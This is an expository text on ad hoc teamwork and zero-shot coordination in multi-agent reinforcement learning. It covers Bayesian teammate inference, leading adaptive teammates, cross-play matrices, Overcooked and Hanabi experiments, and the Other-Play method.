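Suppose a robot soccer player joins a teammate that may be one of two types. Type L passes left with probability 0.9, and type R does so with probability 0.2. The newcomer initially considers both types equally likely.

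| Passes seen | Probability if type L | Probability if type R | Belief in type L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Left, left | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Left, left, left | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| Left, left, left, right | 0.0729 | 0.0064 | 0.92 |

After one left pass, the newcomer expects the next pass to go left with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77, which is a good reason to run left. A single right pass later lowers its confidence but doesn't reverse its conclusion.

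Mirsky and colleagues describe two common ways for the agent to turn this belief into an action. It can plan by simulating how teammates of each type would respond, which suits teams with a new mixture of known types. Or it can prepare a policy for each known team in advance and choose among them, which works better for tasks with very many states or actions.

Bayes' rule can also make an agent confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the teammate is neither type and passes left 55% of the time. After 55 left and 45 right passes, the odds are more than 50,000 to 1 in favour of type R, which passes left only 20% of the time. This happens because the rule compares only the types on the list, and type R fits the mixture slightly better than type L does. Gu and colleagues criticise earlier methods because a fixed list may not cover the teammates an agent meets. A teammate can also change its behaviour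 partway through, and an agent that is almost certain of the old type will need many observations to revise its belief.

### Recognising teams from experience

PLASTIC, a method by Barrett, Stone and others, applies Bayes' rule to teams that the agent has worked with before. Mirsky and colleagues describe a version called PLASTIC-Policy, which doesn't need an explicit model of each teammate's choices. For each known team, the agent finds the recorded moment most like the present one and compares what happened next with what happens now. If one team's robots had moved to the left of the box and another's had waited by the door, a move to the left makes the first team more likely. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, PLASTIC requires the agent to see the full state and its teammates' actions, which a robot with one camera usually can't do.

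LIAM, a method by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, replaces the list of types with a learned description of the teammates. It adds a second network to the agent. As Taylor-Davies and colleagues explain, an encoder condenses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder uses the embedding to predict what the teammates are seeing and doing. The two are trained together so that the embedding contains information about the teammates, and the policy receives it as an extra input. Teammates with similar habits can then have similar embeddings, and a new teammate's embedding can fall between those of familiar ones.

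Gu and colleagues' method, ODITS, also learns a continuous description, but doesn't train it to predict the teammates' next actions. During training, one encoder receives the full state and the teammates' actions, and learns to produce an output that helps estimate the team's return. A second encoder learns to approximate that output from the controlled agent's own observations. After training, the agent uses only the second encoder.

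An agent doesn't always gain from such a model. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested their own method with and without a component much like LIAM's. The component helped most when the agent could observe little about its teammate's goals, and less when a visible cue already revealed them.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed RecBayes to work without access to the full state or the teammates' actions, even in training. It trains a separate policy with each known team and records what the agent saw and did. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the episode, then learns to identify the team from these records. When the agent is deployed, the network assigns a probability to each known team after every step, and the agent mixes the policies in those proportions. If the network assigns 0.8 to a team whose policy would go north and 0.2 to one whose policy would go east, the agent goes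 north 80% of the time. Each policy is trained with a single team, so none of them has learned to take an action just to find out which team the agent is with.

Like the 2010 procedure, the tests replace a random member of a working team with a newcomer. In the foraging task, agents gather around apples to pick them up, and in the pursuit task they surround prey. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. In some tests, the newcomer has to recognise which of three strategies its teammates are using. In others, it knows the team's strategy but not the task, which can require each agent to approach from a particular side. The table shows the average number of steps teams took to finish on a 10 × 10 grid with the version of RecBayes built on PPO.

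| What the agent had to recognise | Original member | Agent told the answer | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: the team | 11 | 16 | 19 | 230 |
| Foraging: the task | 9 | 34 | 67 | 412 |
| Pursuit: the team | 42 | 32 | 33 | 271 |
| Pursuit: the task | 12 | 18 | 79 | 458 |

RecBayes recognised its teams well. When the task was unknown, it was much slower than an agent that knew the task, although its classifier identified tasks more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that doubt about the task harms performance more than doubt about the team, and approaching a target from the wrong side for a few steps could well have this effect. They rescale the results so that random actions score 0 and the original member scores 1. RecBayes scores 0.85 in the last row, even though the job took more than six times as long as with the original team, because random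 actions are so slow that almost any sensible policy scores well. The tests also cover only teams that the agent had practised with, so they don't show how it would deal with a new one.

### Leading a teammate

An agent that has recognised its teammate can choose the best response to that teammate's behaviour. If the teammate adapts, the agent may do better by steering how the teammate behaves. For example, a good player in a pick-up game might make a few precise passes early on to show the others how to use that player's strengths.

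Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, work out how to steer the simplest kind of adaptive teammate, one that assumes the controlled agent will repeat its last action and plays the best response to that action. The two agents repeatedly act at the same time and share the payoffs below.

| | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 | Teammate plays 3 |
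|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled agent plays 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Controlled agent plays 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Controlled agent plays 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Both agents begin by playing 1, which earns the team 25. If the teammate never changed, the controlled agent could do no better than to keep playing 1. Because the teammate adapts, the controlled agent can lead it to the joint action worth 40. One way is to switch to 3 immediately. The teammate, still expecting 1, plays 1, and the team gets 0. In the next round, the teammate responds with 3, and the team gets 40 from then on. Compared with getting 40 every round, the sequence 25, 0, 40 loses 15 + 40 = 55.

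Going through action 2 takes a round longer but loses less, because it avoids the round worth nothing. The controlled agent plays 2 while the teammate still plays 1, for a payoff of 10. It then plays 3 while the teammate responds to the 2, for 33, and after that both play 3, for 40. Compared with earning 40 every round, the sequence 25, 10, 33, 40 loses 15 + 30 + 7 = 52.

A teammate with a longer memory changes the answer. If it responds to the average of the last three actions, the controlled agent has to repeat each new action before the teammate follows. Jumping straight to 3 then costs 95 and the gradual route 96, so the jump is better. (The paper gives 106 for the gradual route, because it counts the first round as a loss of 25 instead of 15.)

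Finding the best route takes longer the more actions the teammate remembers. In under 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, the algorithm could solve games with 60 actions per agent when the teammate remembered one action, but only 4 per agent when it remembered five. A gradual route can be best in other games too. Among randomly generated games with a one-action memory, it was best from at least one starting point in 44 of 1,000 games with three actions per agent, and in 928 of 1,000 games with ten.

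With a single teammate, the controlled agent can always reach the best outcome by playing its own part and waiting. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that this is not always true with two teammates. In the paper's example, teammates B and C each respond to the other two agents' last actions.

| | B plays 1, C plays 1 | B plays 1, C plays 2 | B plays 2, C plays 1 | B plays 2, C plays 2 |
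|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled agent plays 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Controlled agent plays 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

B and C start with action 1. Whatever the controlled agent does, B and C each see the other playing 1 and do best to stay with it. The outcome worth 20 requires both to switch at the same time, so the controlled agent can reach only 8. A designer who controlled all three would choose 20. When the controlled agent can't lead the team to the best outcome, Agmon and Stone's algorithm finds the best outcome, or repeating cycle of outcomes, that it can reach, and the path there that loses the least payoff.

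These calculations assume that the controlled agent knows how its teammates respond. Agmon and Stone also consider an agent that doesn't know whether its single teammate is a follower, a leader, or a leader that believes the controlled agent is a follower. In their example, an agent that guesses correctly loses 12 with the first type, nothing with the second and 6 with the third. If all three are equally likely, planning for a follower has the lowest expected loss, at 14, and loses at most 17 if the guess is wrong. Planning for a fellow leader loses 14.6 on average and up to 22 if the guess is wrong. As with types in general, the agent has to consider what happens if it is wrong about its teammate, as well as how to act with each possible teammate.

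### When agents learn to model their partners unprompted

LIAM and RecBayes have parts built for recognising teammates. Mon-Williams and colleagues asked whether a plain recurrent network would learn to do this from the team's reward alone. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup. The jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The partners were quick at some jobs and slow at others. Their waits between actions ranged from 1 to 9 steps in training and from 0 to 10 in testing, and only waits of 2 and 3 steps occurred in both. The controlled agent couldn't see these numbers, but it could tell its partner which job to do.

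Agents trained with many partners delivered more soup than agents trained with one partner or agents without memory. They also more reliably gave their partners the jobs that suited them. To test whether the agents' memory held information about the partner, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's speed from it. The classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work.

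They were least accurate for agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign the jobs. These agents' memory held less information about the partner's speed than the memory of agents trained with only one partner. This fits the theory of best responses, since a partner's speed is worth remembering if it changes what the agent should do. An agent that decides who cooks and who serves needs to know who is fast, while an agent that can't decide may act much the same with a fast or a slow partner.

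The agents could also cope with a change of partner. Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at the first job with one that was fast at the second. The agents moved the new partner to the job it was good at, and soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested.

In another experiment, the controlled agent could see only its own square and what it was holding, not its partner. Partners differed in how often they acted at random. Agents trained with a range of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, against 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These scores show that the agents adapted, or at least learned a policy that works with both good and bad partners. They are weaker evidence of a partner model than the classifiers' readings of memory in the first experiment.

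Jing and colleagues obtained far worse results in October 2026 with methods that rely on the same hope. In-context reinforcement learning trains a sequence model, usually a transformer, on long records of agents performing tasks. The model is then supposed to improve at a new task by reading its own recent history, without any change to its weights. This has worked in single-agent tasks, and an unfamiliar teammate looks like another unfamiliar environment.

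The benchmark uses OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only the 5 × 5 area around it and the recipe changes after each correct delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The researchers produced 80 partners by reinforcement learning, partly with code from JaxAHT, a library for ad hoc teamwork, and trained an agent with each one. They recorded 1.2 billion steps and kept the best 150 million. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learned to imitate how those agents improved over many episodes. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learned to predict an expert's action from a sample of experience. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, learned from the same data to maximise return.

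For the tests, Jing and colleagues replaced the trained partners with four families of hand-written ones, ranging from cooks that did almost nothing on their own to cooks that could run the kitchen alone. The table shows the average return.

| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar kitchens, new partners | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Two new kitchens, new partners | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

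The trained agents did about as well as random actions in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. The positive scores came mostly from the partner. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners scored 40 points when paired with AD or DPT and between 35 and 40 when paired with an agent that acted at random. In one kitchen, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random actions scored 0. The agents also did not improve over their 100 episodes with each partner, as in-context learning is supposed to make them do.

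The researchers tried several remedies. Showing the models their partner's actions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Lengthening the history from 250 to 2,000 steps made no consistent difference, larger models brought modest gains, and replacing the transformer with a recurrent network barely helped. The overall result was the same with unfamiliar partners trained by reinforcement learning, which resembled the training partners more closely. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained for each test partner, so it doesn't show how many points an agent could have scored with the least helpful cooks.

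The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate why one kind of agent adapted and the other didn't. Mon-Williams and colleagues let their agents practise with partners directly, while Jing and colleagues trained theirs on recordings. The partners in the first study were also much more alike. In its main experiments, they all ran the same two networks at different speeds, and the controlled agent had a simple way to use what it learned about them. Jing and colleagues propose giving agents a dedicated component for inferring who their partner is, and training them to take actions that help them find out.

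## Why jointly trained agents fail with partners they did not train with

Company A might try a shortcut. It could train three robots together, as in fully cooperative learning, and send one of them to join Company B's two. The robot would arrive with an excellent record, but that record comes from lifts with the teammates it trained with, and it is a poor guide to lifts with anyone else. The argument goes like this:

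1. Many tasks have several joint policies that reach the best return.
2. Joint training settles on one of them for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the random numbers it started from.
3. A partner from a separate training run may have settled on another, and halves of two good joint policies can make a bad one.
4. An agent's return with its training partners therefore doesn't predict its return with strangers.

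### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a one-move game. Two players who can't communicate each pick one of ten levers, and they score only if they pick the same one. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9.

In self-play, one training run trains both players to maximize J(π₁, π₂). At first the players pull levers at random. Eventually, by chance, they match slightly more often on one lever, such as lever 3. Each player then gains by pulling lever 3 more, which makes it a better choice for the partner, until both always pull it. Their return is then 1, the highest possible in the game, so a run that finds the best return never ends on the 0.9 lever.

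Two separate runs settle on the same one of the nine levers with probability 1/9, so a pair made up of one player from each run earns 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. In 30 runs by Hu and colleagues, the self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, as expected. Each agent still plays a best response to the partner it trained with. It could not have learned from the game which lever a stranger would choose, because swapping the labels of levers 3 and 7, for example, leaves the game unchanged.

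"Always pull lever 3" is a convention, a way of coordinating that works only if teammates follow it too. A different convention would have worked just as well. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats each convention as a set of policies that earn a high return with one another. In its example, English speakers form one set, French speakers form another, and an agent that can speak both languages belongs to both.

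### Testing the premises

Having several best joint policies causes failures with new partners only if agents from different policies work badly together. Suppose two robots each sweep their own aisle and can go round it in either direction. There are four best joint policies, but a robot trained under one works just as well with a partner trained under another, because neither robot's direction affects the other's work.

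Signals often have this property. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out for 0. Each pair trained together develops its own code, and there are 24 codes that give every number a different action. Two codes drawn at random agree on one number in four on average, so a Bob who uses his old code with an Alice he did not train with averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per round. Over the game's 16 rounds he loses 8 points on average, whereas he would score 16 with his own partner and 0 by bailing out every time. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could work out the new code as he plays, but self-play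 gave him no reason to learn how to do this.

Agents can also form conventions about how to respond to earlier rounds of a game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round game in which two players try to pick the same lever out of two, and see each other's first choice before making the second. One pair picks at random in the first round and repeats its choices after a match. Another pair also picks at random but switches levers after a match. Neither pair favours a lever, and both plans are equally good. But if a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they will always pick different levers in the second round after matching in the first.

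The argument fails when a task has a single best joint policy and every run finds it, because agents from different runs are then interchangeable. But runs don't always find it. If one run of the climbing game finds the best outcome, A with A, and another stops at B with B, a pair made of one agent from each gets −30. So the number of joint policies where training can stop matters more than the number of best ones. A single best plan also doesn't determine what an agent should do in situations that never arise when every agent follows it, and a stranger can easily create such a situation.

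How well separately trained agents coordinate also depends on how arbitrarily training picks a convention. Suppose a match earns 1, a mismatch earns 0, and a run settles on convention k with probability pₖ. Agents from two separate runs then earn Σ pₖ² on average. For nine equally likely levers, this is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with five equally good cards, in which one run may learn "always pick green" and another "always pick purple". If each card were equally likely to be learned, the average would be 1/5. In the nine-lever game, if some quirk of the algorithm led to lever 3 in 90% of runs and to the other eight equally often in the rest, agents from two runs would earn about 0.81. The quirk would not help an agent coordinate with a person, or with an agent trained by another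 algorithm, unless that partner happened to share it.

In some realistic tasks, agents do no worse with partners they did not train with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports results for driving agents from five separate self-play runs. In every pair of cities tested, agents from different runs drove together about as successfully as agents from the same run. This is likely because lanes and junctions already settle most of what drivers would otherwise have to agree on.

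The best joint return is still a ceiling for strangers, and how far below it they fall is a matter for experiment.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

The usual experiment is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. The runs normally use the same program and differ only in their seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. For S runs of a two-player task, let X(i, j) be the expected return when run i supplies player 1 and run j supplies player 2. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard summary scores:

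mean self-play = (1/S) Σ X(i, i)

mean cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ X(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between the self-play and cross-play scores. Researchers usually show all the values of X in a grid called the cross-play matrix, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else.

The grip game, with ten lifts worth 10 each, is a small example. Agents A and B always grip the long sides, and C always grips the short sides. D guesses once and then copies its partner, and E grips at random.

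| | A (long) | B (long) | C (short) | D (copies) | E (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| B (long) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| C (short) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| D (copies) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| E (random) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Mean self-play is 80 and mean cross-play is 58.5. The block of 100s in the top left corner means that A and B follow the same convention, and the zeros show that C follows a different one. *ConventionPlay* found distinct blocks of this kind among its own trained agents. D scores high with every partner that has a fixed habit, but it averages only 50 with a copy of itself, because two copiers that start with different grips keep swapping them forever. E also scores 50 with itself, so self-play scores can't distinguish D, the most useful partner in the table, from E, the least useful.

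Averages can hide these failures. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters, with some pairs doing well and others badly, so an experiment needs enough seeds to sample every cluster. They first discard incompetent agents. In their experiment, 11 of 22 versions of a program scored too low in self-play to keep. Another version produced three weak agents out of eight. If each of the eight plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings and can lower the average substantially. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each agent in only one pairing when they estimate how uncertain an average is.

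### Cooks with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test with people as the strangers, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which each soup takes three onions and 20 steps of cooking, and earns 20 points when served. They made five kitchens, each with its own difficulty, and recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people in each. They used half of the games to train a model to imitate human play, and the other half to train a second model to stand in for people in tests.

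The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Because a clumsy partner lowers any agent's score, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the stand-in to see how high a score was possible with that partner. The self-play agents fell well short of that score, while an agent trained with the first human model came much closer.

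Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than it had been with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do.

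Some of the habits were easy to see. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk round a central counter, an agent usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction for a given part of the job, so it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

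An agent that practises with a human model also meets more varied situations, and that variety alone, rather than the absence of clashing habits, might explain why it did better. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because of a planning program they had tested in two kitchens. The planner could work out an action for any situation, familiar or not, yet it also did far worse with the stand-in than with itself. Much of its loss seemed to come from expecting its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when human play was much slower. Even so, they allowed that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

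### Three causes of a low score

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) took up that possibility and distinguished three causes of a gap, which the box example can illustrate. First, the robots' conventions may clash, so that robot 1 and its new partner both go for the left side because their training runs assigned the sides differently. Second, the partner may take the correct side but arrive by a route that robot 1 never saw in training, and robot 1 stops moving. Third, robot 1 may be bad at lifting boxes.

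Incompetence is the easiest cause of failure to detect, because it lowers the self-play score too. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that a team trained with MAPPO in an Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room earned 18.5 together, while one of its agents earned 3.0 with ten new partners. The paper attributes the fall to rigid conventions. But 18.5 is less than the value of one soup, and fully trained agents tested in the same kitchen by Gessler and colleagues earned 259 with their own partners and 257 with strangers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different partners, but the low scores in the first study are probably due more to short training than to conventions.

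An agent can fail with a new partner because their conventions clash or because the partner puts it in unfamiliar situations, and these causes can be hard to tell apart. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any button. Each button has two bulbs, and the even-numbered one lights up for a cat and the odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need to agree on a convention, since the bulb always reveals the animal. But ten pairs trained in self-play failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every Alice. If one policy can do well with every partner, as here, the low scores don't come from incompatible conventions.

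For Overcooked, they designed a test that exposes an agent to more situations without letting it practise with strangers. They trained ten agents, pausing at intervals to have every pair play together, and saved every tenth state of the kitchen from these games. Each agent then resumed training with itself, but every episode began from a randomly chosen saved state. The agents never learned alongside one another, so they could not develop a shared convention. Any improvement in cross-play should therefore come from being more familiar with the situations strangers create. The table gives average scores.

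| Overcooked kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | With saved states: self-play | With saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked's gap comes mostly from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained, so unfamiliar situations may not be the only cause there. The first two kitchens had no gap, probably because they have few good strategies and separate runs learn much the same one.

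Asymmetric Advantages is also the kitchen where Carroll and colleagues saw agents wait at the wrong pot. The two studies trained their agents differently, but together they suggest that cross-play can miss some failures. If every run learns to use only the top pot, agents from different runs will work perfectly together but still fail with a person who uses both pots.

### Games that need an agreement

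OvercookedV2 gives the cooks different information, so familiarity is not enough. In its new kitchens, only one cook can see the current recipe. In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, that cook can press a button to show the recipe to its partner, for a small penalty. The Test-Time kitchens have no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered dish was right. In the Demo Cook kitchens, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each kitchen and averaged the scores over all pairings.

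| OvercookedV2 kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | With saved states: self-play | With saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
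| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 to 195 with their training partners but only −81 to 40 with strangers. In four of the six kitchens, pairs of strangers scored below 0, which is what two cooks would score by standing still all game. Recordings of the games show that agents trained together had learned to signal the recipe with arbitrary acts, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, which avoided the penalty for pressing the button. Strangers didn't know what these signals meant, so some pairs stalled completely and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish, losing points each time.

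Saved states helped much less than in the original game, which suggests that clashing conventions were the main cause. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, however, the gap shrank from 136 points to 58, so more than half of it seems to have come from unfamiliar situations. Scores also varied widely. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, ordinary cross-play averaged −55 with a standard deviation of 124, so a typical pair may have scored far from the average.

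Scores fell similarly in the card game Yōkai, where players have to group face-down cards by colour without talking. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and then reveals a hint card or places one on the table. A player can instead end the game, which scores more the earlier it happens, provided the cards are correctly grouped. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) trained 12 pairs of agents with IPPO on a two-player version with nine cards. They kept showing each agent the colours it had already seen, so it did not have to remember them. Over 5,000 games, the average score was 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play.

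Most of the points come from ending early at the right moment. Agents playing with the partners they trained with did this in 89% of games, and agents playing with strangers did it in 18%. Strangers ended early much less often, and when they did, they were right only half the time. They scored below 4, which is what a cautious pair would get by using every hint correctly and never ending early.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that general difficulty can't explain this, because agents too weak for the game would have done badly in self-play as well. That happened in the original 16-card game, where self-play and cross-play both averaged 0.0, so those scores can't be used to judge how well the agents coordinate with strangers. The high self-play score with nine cards rules out incompetence, but it doesn't show whether agents misread a stranger's moves or struggle because the situation is unfamiliar.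 Simple classifiers read the cards' colours from an agent's memory less accurately when its partner was a stranger, but either cause could produce that result. Unfamiliarity could also have affected the classifiers, because the researchers trained them only on self-play games.

The gap is not inevitable in either game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) found that, by November 2026, language-model coding agents were writing programs that played almost as well with strangers as with their own partners in most versions of both games.

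### A high score with other seeds is not enough

In Hanabi, another cooperative card game, self-play scores can be a poor guide to how well agents play with unfamiliar partners. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour and number. A perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a self-play method called SAD, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own partners but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues also trained 12 agents with the same method while having them predict whether each card was playable. These agents averaged 24.09 in self-play, almost the same as before, but 17.65 in cross-play.

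An agent can also do well in cross-play and still do badly with people. Hu and colleagues tested an existing self-play agent that scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, each played one game with it. They averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the pair had made too many mistakes. Chirra and colleagues accordingly treat good cross-play between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

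## Coordinating with strangers who follow the same learning rule

Company A and Company B could help their robots work together without sharing any policies by agreeing, before either starts training, on how both will train. In 2020 Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule designers should adopt if their agents must later work together on tasks that aren't yet known. Finding such a rule is the problem of zero-shot coordination. It assumes less control than fully cooperative learning, because someone else trains the partner, but more knowledge than ad hoc teamwork, because the partner is trained with the same rule.

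*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* turns this into a game between designers:

1. Each designer receives the same task, but with new random names for the states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer applies the learning rule and trains a complete team.
3. Each keeps the agent that will fill its own place and discards the others.
4. The agents they kept play one episode together, and the team's return is the score.

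The new names stop the designers from agreeing to "always pull lever 3", because lever 3 is a different lever in each copy of the task. Suppose two designers, A and B, both use the learning rule σ, and their runs produce the joint policies (π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴬ) and (π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴮ). The problem is then to find

max E[J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ)] over σ.

The goal is to find a learning rule instead of a policy, and that rule must produce two policies that work together even though they were trained in separate runs.

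Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives the same reward. Their definition doesn't mention an agreed learning rule, but whether the partner follows one can change the best action. In the lever game, the best response to a partner from ordinary self-play is to pull any of the nine levers with a reward of 1. This yields 0.11 on average, while the 0.9 lever yields nothing. If the partner follows a good shared rule, the best choice is the 0.9 lever, which then yields its reward every time. An agent that is ideal under the shared-rule formalism can therefore be useless with some of the partners that Mirsky and colleagues' definition allows.

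### Four kinds of stranger

The partners that researchers call "strangers" vary widely in how much they differ from an agent's training partner. The table orders them by how much they have in common with the agent.

| The partner comes from | What the two agents still share |
|---|---|
| Another seed | The learning rule, the program and all its settings |
| Another implementation | The learning rule, as two programmers understood it |
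| Another algorithm | The task and its reward |
| A person | The task and its reward, with no training run at all on the partner's side |

Most experiments test agents only with partners trained from other random seeds, because researchers can produce more of these by rerunning the same program. Strictly, zero-shot coordination also requires success with partners from other implementations of the same algorithm. The definition doesn't cover people or agents trained with other algorithms, although many researchers study zero-shot coordination because they want agents that can work with people.

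### Averaging over the symmetries of a task

Hu and colleagues' own answer was a rule called Other-Play. It relies on the task's symmetries, which are ways of renaming states, actions and observations that leave all the probabilities and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 3 and 7 is a symmetry of the lever game. Swapping lever 3 with the 0.9 lever isn't, because the reward would change. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximises

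E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))], with φ₁ and φ₂ drawn at random from the symmetries.

In practice, the training program renames the task separately for each player before each episode. If both players have learned to pull lever 3, the renaming sends them to different levers eight times out of nine, so their expected reward is 1/9. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so renaming never moves it. Both players can pull it every time for a reward of 0.9, and this is what they learn to do under Other-Play.

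A game about a cat and a dog shows how the Other-Play learning rule treats signals. In the version used in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob doesn't. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or bail out and earn 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bails out and earns 1. A pair using the light earns 10 if they agree on what it means and loses 10 if their codes are opposite. Other-Play averages these two outcomes, which makes either code worth 0, so it selects showing the animal, which earns 10 − 3 = 7 with anyone who plays sensibly.

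Other-Play needs a list of the symmetries before training starts. In a card game it may be obvious that the colours are interchangeable, but in general, finding symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Forkel and colleagues mention a method that learns symmetries from experience, but it finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

Even with a complete list, two runs of Other-Play can learn incompatible plans that are tied for best. This happens in the two-round lever game described earlier, where one pair repeats its choices after a match and another pair switches. A renaming applies to the whole episode, so "the same lever as last time" means the same thing under every renaming, and both plans are optimal under Other-Play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* suggests that such ties may explain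 why the plain version of Other-Play scored 8 points lower in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play.

The paper also gives a way to break ties. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a neural network whose fixed random weights both designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When each designer chose from 32 policies, separately trained agents coordinated almost perfectly in two small games, and the method is provably optimal in the designers' game set out above. The paper nevertheless rejects it as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because a shared random network is the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. The paper therefore proposes a stricter setting in which designers may share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code, and acknowledges that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

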